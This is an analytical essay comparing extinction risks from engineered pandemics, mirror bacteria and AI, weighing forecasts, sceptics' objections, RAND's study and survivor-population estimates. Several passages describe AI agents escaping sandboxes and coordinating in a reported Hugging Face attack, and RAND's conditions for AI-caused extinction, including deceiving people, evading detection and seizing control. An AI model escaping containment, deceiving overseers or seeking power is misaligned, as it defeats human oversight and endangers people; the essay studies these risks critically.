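Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated this and other risks. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, compared them with older estimates, including one from the forecasting website Metaculus:

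| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% |
| Biological risk experts | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 1.01% |
| Metaculus | More than 95% of people dead by 2100 | 0.17% |
| Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.012% |

The two tournament figures include natural diseases as well as engineered ones. Only seven biological risk experts answered, and the tournament had recruited partly from organisations that study existential risk. The experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons attacks, but their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of more than 80. Williams suggests that at least one group may not have connected its overall estimate to its answers about these routes. The experts may also have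 had other routes in mind, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

These results count against ranking pandemics first. Every group in the tournament thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. Even Ord, whose estimate for pandemics is the highest in the table, puts the risk from unaligned AI three times as high.

### Whether an extinction-level pathogen is possible

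James Fodor, who reviewed Ord's book, thinks 1 in 30 is much too high. He argues that five things would all have to be true. A pathogen able to kill everyone would have to be biologically possible, making it would have to become technically feasible, and somebody would have to make and release it. Governments would then have to fail to contain it, and medicine would have to fail to stop it.

Fodor doubts even the first of these. The deadliest disease he knows of that passes readily between people kills about 90% of those it infects. If 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. It would also have to spread before symptoms revealed it, in every climate and among people of every age and genetic background. Improving one trait may also weaken another. When researchers made a deadly bird flu spread through the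 air between ferrets, none of the animals that caught it that way died.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept most of these obstacles. They add that the worst attack might use several pathogens together, which would partly solve the problem that no single one is likely to have every trait. But using several would multiply the work, and Fodor thinks that nobody who would want to carry out such an attack could do the work needed for even one pathogen. Nobody could know whether a new pathogen would kill people everywhere without testing it on large numbers of people, which would be very hard to hide.

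A state could hide more, but Fodor doubts that it would want such a weapon. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows what they do and nobody has a good defence. A government could prove it had a deadly new pathogen only by revealing enough for others to prepare against it. The secret Soviet programme shows that states don't always follow this logic, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state has tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

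Fodor also points out that one country with a successful response would be enough to prevent extinction. This and the testing problem are his best arguments, and they make 1 in 30 hard to defend as an estimate of extinction. They are much weaker arguments against a global catastrophe, because a pathogen could meet none of Fodor's conditions for extinction and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Its makers also would not need to know in advance how well it would work.

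### How AI changes the estimate

Much of the argument since 2022 has been about whether AI could supply the skill that would-be attackers lack. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

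The median expert gave a 0.3% chance for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median participant expected that to happen after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

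The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts gave that figure for a milestone they thought was years away, and a model that writes excellent advice may not help a beginner who has never done the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

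The result was very different for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both findings can be true if AI provides knowledge much more easily than practical skill.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI increased the success rate from 5% to 25%.

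The models in that trial are now well over a year old. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) says that AI now outperforms experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Scientists have also used AI to produce novel viruses. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that this is a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone shows that an AI-designed weapon works. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence that some people want such help, but not that anyone got a working weapon from it.

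All these forecasts concern epidemics that kill 100,000 people, about one person in 80,000. The power law allows a crude extrapolation to extinction. Assuming one attack a year, it implies a 0.3% yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 100,000 people, which happens to match the experts' baseline. If AI made attacks of every size five times as likely, the extinction risk would also rise fivefold, from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 1,400 per century, still far below the 2% in the 2008 survey. AI might also raise the likelihood of the worst attacks more than that of small ones, by making extreme pathogens easier to design, but neither trial measured that.

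### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria do not exist, but they are among the most alarming organisms in this debate. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. Its DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the predators of bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not be able to fight it.

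On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria, backed by a 299-page technical report. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they feared that an accidental leak could spread deadly infections uncontrollably among people, animals and plants. An ordinary pandemic eventually ends, but an organism that lived in soil and seawater could keep infecting survivors. One reason to doubt the worst case is that mirror bacteria would find little food in the right form. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* argues that a lack of predators might let them multiply anyway. It adds that some of the people behind the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

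Scientists and advisory bodies have since called for restraint in mirror-life research, but none of their statements or proposals binds a government. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts at a summit called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee then recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the harder question of which earlier stages of research to allow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, which could prepare for government action.

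*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying. If both are right, mirror life adds almost nothing to the risk over the next ten years, though it could add more later in the century. BBC Science Focus also reports a warning that other research might accidentally bring it closer. Avoiding it requires only that the few laboratories able to attempt it hold back, which will be easier to arrange now than after somebody has succeeded.

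### Whether defences can keep up

Fodor expects defences to improve at least as fast as weapons, because far more people work on curing disease than on causing it. Covid vaccines are some evidence for this. Several were ready within a year, although experts had expected one to take at least a couple of years and earlier vaccines had usually taken a decade or more. But a fast-spreading pathogen could reach most of the world in less than a year, so other measures have to slow it first.

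Metagenomic sequencing is one of the two technologies Ord is most hopeful about. It reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. A doctor could use it to test a patient with an unexplained illness, and a health agency could use it to monitor waste water or airport air for an unfamiliar sequence that keeps becoming more common, perhaps before anyone feels ill. Ord thinks China would probably have acted quickly in 2019 if it had been able to see that the new virus was closely related to SARS.

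The other is clean indoor air, using better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. If each infected person infects R others on average, an outbreak shrinks once people cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R, which is two-thirds for R = 3 and 90% for R = 10. Cleaner air would help even if it achieved only part of that cut. It works against pathogens nobody has identified, requires little effort from the public, and would reduce colds and flu in the meantime. Research on it also doesn't help attackers.

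Ord's other lessons from Covid are discouraging. Countries united against the virus for a few months and then split along the usual political lines. The World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control performed worse than he had expected. Many people in biosecurity had predicted a burst of spending followed by neglect, but there was hardly any burst. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats Covid as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring.

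The main problem for defenders is speed. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software can improve within months while filters have to be installed building by building. Some defences can be updated as quickly as software, including safeguards in AI models and checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA. The experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if strong safeguards and compulsory checks were also in place. The lower estimate assumed that the most advanced models would remain proprietary, because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments should decide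 in advance which warning signs will trigger action.

Defences against ordinary outbreaks may also do little against the worst case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would cut deaths from most biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who could build a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably design it to defeat medicine. Designing one to get through an air filter is probably harder, so filtering air would probably protect people better against an extreme attack than stockpiling existing drugs.

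## The case against putting AI extinction first

People who doubt that AI will kill everyone disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, so refuting one of their views does not refute the others. Some think AI is too limited to take over. Others expect it to transform society, but slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. A third group thinks talk of extinction does harm whatever the odds, because it distracts from what AI is doing now.

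### LeCun on what present AI lacks

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Of the three, only LeCun isn't deeply worried about AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity.

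Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported the reasons LeCun gave in Seoul in October 2026. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He thinks progress will require a new kind of system that can perceive its surroundings and predict what comes next. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman system can suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also thinks that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

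Mathematics and software are important exceptions because AI research depends heavily on both, so an AI that is good at them could help build the systems LeCun says are missing. The comparison with jets is also too reassuring, because engineers could learn from crashes, whereas people might not survive a superintelligence's first serious failure.

LeCun blames OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also blames bad engineering. He says in an interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*) that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

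They are probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the attack. But a sandbox only limits what agents can reach, and the attack was also a failure of alignment. Calling such incidents preventable is reassuring only if companies prevent them, and LeCun himself says many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun once called the idea of an AI apocalypse "preposterously ridiculous". An article in UnHerd compares this to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal in 1933 of the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and argues that when two eminent experts disagree about their own subject, the rest of us should be uncertain. That is a fair answer to "zero concerns", but it doesn't support any particular probability, and one famous mistake doesn't show how often dismissive experts are wrong.

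### Fodor's objections to Ord's estimate

James Fodor, who doubted that an extinction-level pathogen is possible, makes a more detailed case against Ord's 10% for unaligned AI. He divides the route to catastrophe into four steps and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| Within a century, somebody develops AI that outperforms people at essentially everything | 50% |
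| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% |
| It kills everyone, or keeps control permanently and greatly reduces humanity's prospects | 10% |

Multiplying Fodor's numbers gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor warns against taking his numbers very seriously and gives them mainly to show how much he and Ord disagree.

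Fodor's main argument about power is that gaining it takes more than intelligence. Human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously, because people learned to cooperate on a larger scale and to build on what earlier generations knew. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained a large share of world power. Fodor replies that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation. They mostly took over existing organisations by inspiring loyalty and fear, and an AI without a body might struggle to do that.

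But if cooperation and shared knowledge made humans powerful, AI may be well placed to gain power the same way. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the Hugging Face attack showed that such copies can coordinate. Fodor's point about loyalty is stronger, since an AI that needed people to run its power stations would have to keep them obedient. Their loyalty would matter less if robots could do that work.

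Fodor doubts that an AI would have to maximise a goal, because people often settle for a good enough outcome or follow habits and rules of thumb. He also thought that scientists would probably simulate a whole human brain before they built general AI by other means, and that people could then teach the simulated brain values much as they teach children. Language models have since made that order of events look unlikely.

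Fodor's last objection is that a ruling AI might change its goals, so its control might not be permanent. He accepts that this would not matter if everyone were dead. Even if people survived, a change of goals would not necessarily make the AI give up control.

Fodor was answering a book that offered programs playing Atari games as a proof of concept for general AI, and he doubted that the methods of the time could produce it. Those doubts have held up poorly, but raising the probability of his first step from 50% to 100% only doubles the total, to 0.1%. If we also treat the July attack as a reason to raise the third step to 50%, the total is 0.5%, still a twentieth of Ord's. Most of the remaining gap comes from differing estimates of whether an AI could gain power over humanity and keep it, and better test scores are weak evidence about either.

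However, Fodor's estimate of the risk from AI is 250 times his estimate for engineered pandemics. Using the same method, he puts the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2 in a million. Some of the difference arises because the AI figure also includes futures in which people survive under permanent control. Even so, a person can think Ord greatly exaggerates both dangers and still rank AI first.

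### Whether slow change would protect people

Some sceptics expect much more from AI than LeCun or Fodor does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor introduced this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal".

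Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics make the same mistake of imagining a superintelligence that can overcome every obstacle. This leads the critics to concentrate on slowing the development of AI's abilities. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that weakness lasts, AI will take longer to automate the research that improves it.

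They propose a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it isn't enough for a few companies to align their own models. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence today and want it to become central.

This position fits the evidence of 2026 better than LeCun's does, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. Its main gap is that slow adoption limits only what AI does with people's cooperation. A hospital can take years to approve an AI system, but the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a company's own tests, needed no such approval. Resilience would help against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, whoever caused them. It would help much less against an opponent that could plan around every defence, so its value against extinction depends on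 whether such an opponent is possible.

Slow change can also become impossible to correct. Suppose a government uses AI first to draft tax rules, then to check them, and eventually to decide appeals. It could undo the first step within weeks, but after twenty years few officials might remember how to do the work, and a country that went back to human staff might fall behind its rivals. If this happened across companies, courts and armies, people could lose control without any attack and without ever clearly deciding to give it up.

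Gradual change gives people time to recognise the problem and take back control, but how much that time helps depends on whether their chance of succeeding falls. In an example with invented numbers, that chance starts at 10% a year. If it stays constant, the probability that they haven't succeeded is 12% after 20 years and 0.5% after 50, so time is a very good defence. But if the yearly chance halves every five years, because people depend more and more on AI, there is a 45% probability that they never succeed.

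The possibility of gradually losing control of AI is therefore a serious objection to the claim that slow change is safe, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI will not cause extinction, because people could lose control without anyone being killed.

### Nuclear winter as a better comparison

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accept that AI needs urgent attention, but object to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk comparing it with nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that the comparison relies on an early Cold War picture of sudden, total destruction. They think AI is more like nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways. They say this damage has already begun, with AI-powered disinformation sowing distrust, social media algorithms increasing polarisation and synthetic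 media weakening democracy. They worry that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat could repeat the thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

The 2023 statement compared priorities, though, and didn't say that AI would kill people the way a bomb does. A diffuse, delayed disaster isn't necessarily smaller, either. In the nuclear wars that Xia and colleagues simulated, famine threatened far more people than the weapons killed. If the analogy with nuclear war holds, AI's slow effects should also be worse than its immediate ones.

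The analogy doesn't explain how distrust and polarisation could kill everyone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests an indirect route, arguing that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence. For instance, a government that can't tell a real attack from a fabricated report is more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. On that view, present harms and extinction risk are partly the same problem, and some of the danger people attribute to AI would come from a war or a pandemic that AI had made more likely or more severe.

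### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that this talk draws attention away from the harms of data centres and the military use of AI, and Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Lajoie and Sridhar argue that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical because the unknowns multiply so fast as the forecasts reach further ahead.

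*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, applies a basic rule of risk management. The more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The rule justifies paying some attention to AI extinction even if it is improbable, but it doesn't justify putting AI first, because it applies equally to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried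 about it, but no less worried about present harms.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which do have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation remain an open question. Sinha (2026) says in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI policy in September 2026, and that this has happened at least once a year since 2023. Zhang (2026) reports in China's Science and Technology Daily that the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni worries that portraying AI as the technology that decides humanity's fate could redirect resources and policy. These are informed observations, but neither identifies a law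 or budget that suffered as a result.

It is also hard to tell whether talk of extinction causes the distraction from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from those harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they could do so whether or not they mentioned extinction.

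### What AI researchers worry about most

Sceptics can also point to a University College London survey, which Nature cited in an article in April 2026. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and 3,718 answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, including these:

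| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Zhang reports that only 3% of researchers were worried about existential risk, but the survey didn't ask whether they were worried about it. The 3% excludes any researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misuse. No single worry dominated, and the most common one got only about three times as many answers as existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The three categories closest to the argument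 about unaligned AI add up to at most 8.4%, and the true share may be lower because one answer could count in several categories.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the researchers in a survey by AI Impacts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's perspective. A researcher can also put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening.

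The University College London survey is also old for this subject. Its researchers collected the answers in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, and their final sample was about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can want that for many reasons, so the result doesn't show how many fear extinction, but it makes it hard to use the 3% as evidence that most researchers in late 2026 are relaxed about where AI is heading.

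### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Jordan suggests a motive. Once AI companies go public, he says, their executives will have to explain missed targets every quarter, and saving humanity will be a convenient excuse. He calls their requests for a slowdown "theater".

LeCun believes the effect is nearly the opposite. He calls the talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public and hurts the industry. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press. Jordan answers that people who resign in this way get attention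 and keep their stock options.

Sceptics have commercial interests too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his new company, AMI Labs. He has a commercial reason to say that AI needs a different approach, just as Anthropic has one to present itself as the responsible developer, but we can't judge who is right from their interests.

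A company's selfish motive for issuing a warning makes the warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose we start with a 5% probability that the danger is real. If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, our estimate should stay at 5%. If it would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, our estimate should rise to about 7%. The estimate should fall below 5% only if the company were more likely to issue the warning when there was no danger. It is better to rely on evidence that companies control less, such as METR's investigation of what OpenAI's agents did.

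## Whether any of these dangers could kill everyone

People arguing about AI often blur the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. Scribner notes that when people estimate the chance of "doom", some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Whether a disaster causes extinction depends on what happens to the last few thousand people.

### How many people would have to survive

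In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation of disasters of different sizes:

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | Other damage assumed | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
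| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | None | Less than 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | None | More than 50% |

These answers depend largely on leftover food and tools, which would give survivors a few years to learn to farm and fish without modern industry. Between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming. Rodriguez calls the work a first step and spent only about an hour on some of its questions, so the entries in the last column are informed guesses. The work also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe following the first.

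Scattered survivors are hard to wipe out because every group has to fail. If there are n groups and each has the same independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. Suppose that 800,000 people survive and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out, which is a very pessimistic assumption:

| How the survivors are divided | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
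| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% |

Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for large groups and would go no higher than 80% for a group of 100,000, which cuts the bottom figure to 17%.

Rodriguez's figures assume that the groups' fates are independent, and she accepts that the figures are too low if those fates are linked. A drought in Peru doesn't harm people in Tasmania, but a long winter could ruin harvests everywhere. If there is a 5% chance of a shock that kills everyone in every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, no matter how many groups there are. The dangers that could cause extinction are therefore those that can affect every group.

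### The smallest population that could recover

A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to persist over a given period. A common rule of thumb is 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term. In a small population, relatives soon have to breed with one another. Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) each generation in a population of size N, which is 1% when N is 50 and 0.1% when N is 500. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, notes that researchers have since doubled both numbers, to 100 and 1,000.

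N in this formula is the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the head count because some people have no children and others have many. According to *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, the effective size averages about a tenth of the minimum viable head count. The doubled rule would then require roughly 1,000 people in the short term and 10,000 in the long term. The same paper cites estimates of the minimum for 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults.

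Evidence about humans suggests somewhat lower numbers. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* (Bird, Condie and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that at least 1,300 people had to settle Sahul, the joined landmass of Australia and New Guinea, more than 50,000 years ago to avoid dying out. *Papuan mitochondrial genomes and the settlement of Sahul* gives the modelled range as 1,300 to 1,550. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 and points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several inherited diseases, but it grew quickly. The comparison is slightly optimistic, because those 350 people could trade with millions of neighbours.

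These estimates range from 100 to 10,000 people, which includes the 7,000 survivors in James Fodor's argument about pandemics. The disagreement hardly changes how deadly a disaster would have to be to cause extinction.

Falling below the threshold doesn't make extinction certain either. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 bird and mammal species that had fewer than 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. Of the 51 species that conservationists helped directly, for example by controlling predators or moving animals to better habitat, 61% recovered to at least 100 individuals, compared with only 2% of the other 90. The Mauritius kestrel went from four wild birds in 1974 to several hundred by the late 1990s.

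Nobody would be left to rescue humans in this way, but people can do for themselves much of what conservationists do for kestrels. More importantly, when conservationists dealt with whatever was causing a species to decline, only 2 of 37 species died out. They may have chosen the more promising cases, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to their work. But it suggests that a tiny population has a reasonable chance once whatever was killing it stops.

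### Refuges

Some people already live where a global disaster could not easily reach them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, mentions isolated peoples, submarine crews and disaster shelters. It also cites an argument that new shelters would add only a little protection because these refuges already exist.

People who survived the disaster would still need a group large enough to found a population. A submarine crew is too small by most of the estimates above and may include few women, so its members would have to find other survivors. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. That seems feasible within a generation, unless fear of infection keeps people apart.

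Survivors also need the right skills. The Franklin expedition took more than 100 well-equipped men to the Arctic, and they all slowly died in a region where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. Farmers or fishers would probably be more useful in a refuge than officials.

No refuge protects against every danger. A remote island might keep out a disease but still lose its crops in a nuclear winter, while people in a shelter with ten years of food could survive the winter.

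### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove this. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

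"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, examines three ways an AI might cause human extinction. It finds no plausible way for an AI to do so with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, they could not irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter.

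Vermeer's team could not settle whether pathogens could kill everyone. A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI trying to cause extinction would have to find and kill these people some other way, while the power supplies and data centres it depended on were probably failing.

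The third route, deliberately altering the climate, was harder to reconcile with their hypothesis. They judged that an AI would not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although the researchers found it unclear what AI would contribute. An attacker would also have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitoring.

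On any of these routes, the RAND team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

If it lacked even one, the attempt would fail. The need for human maintainers is probably the biggest obstacle, because people still run the mines, factories and power stations that computers depend on.

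The study makes a good case that no single weapon is likely to kill everyone. It is less convincing about combinations, though it takes them seriously. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if something else then attacked the survivors. The study adds that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived at first.

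### If an AI were already in control

Existential risk researchers soon objected that the RAND study had left out the scenario that worries them most. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to rule it. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise need only enough force, money or influence to make resistance hopeless. It could then cause extinction by any combination of means, over centuries if necessary, and people could no longer prevent it.

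The chance of extinction is much higher when there is no deadline. If humans under an AI's permanent rule had a 10% chance of dying out each century, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be 65%. This would not require a decisive weapon or a single day on which most people died.

The two sides could agree about how hard it is to kill 8 billion people who are free to hide, organise and fight back, but they dispute whether people would still have that freedom. RAND's calculations can't settle this, because they cover what each weapon could do, not whether an AI could first take power and keep it. The critics haven't shown that it could, either. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already existed, and Fodor puts the chance that an AI more capable than people would gain such power at only 10%.

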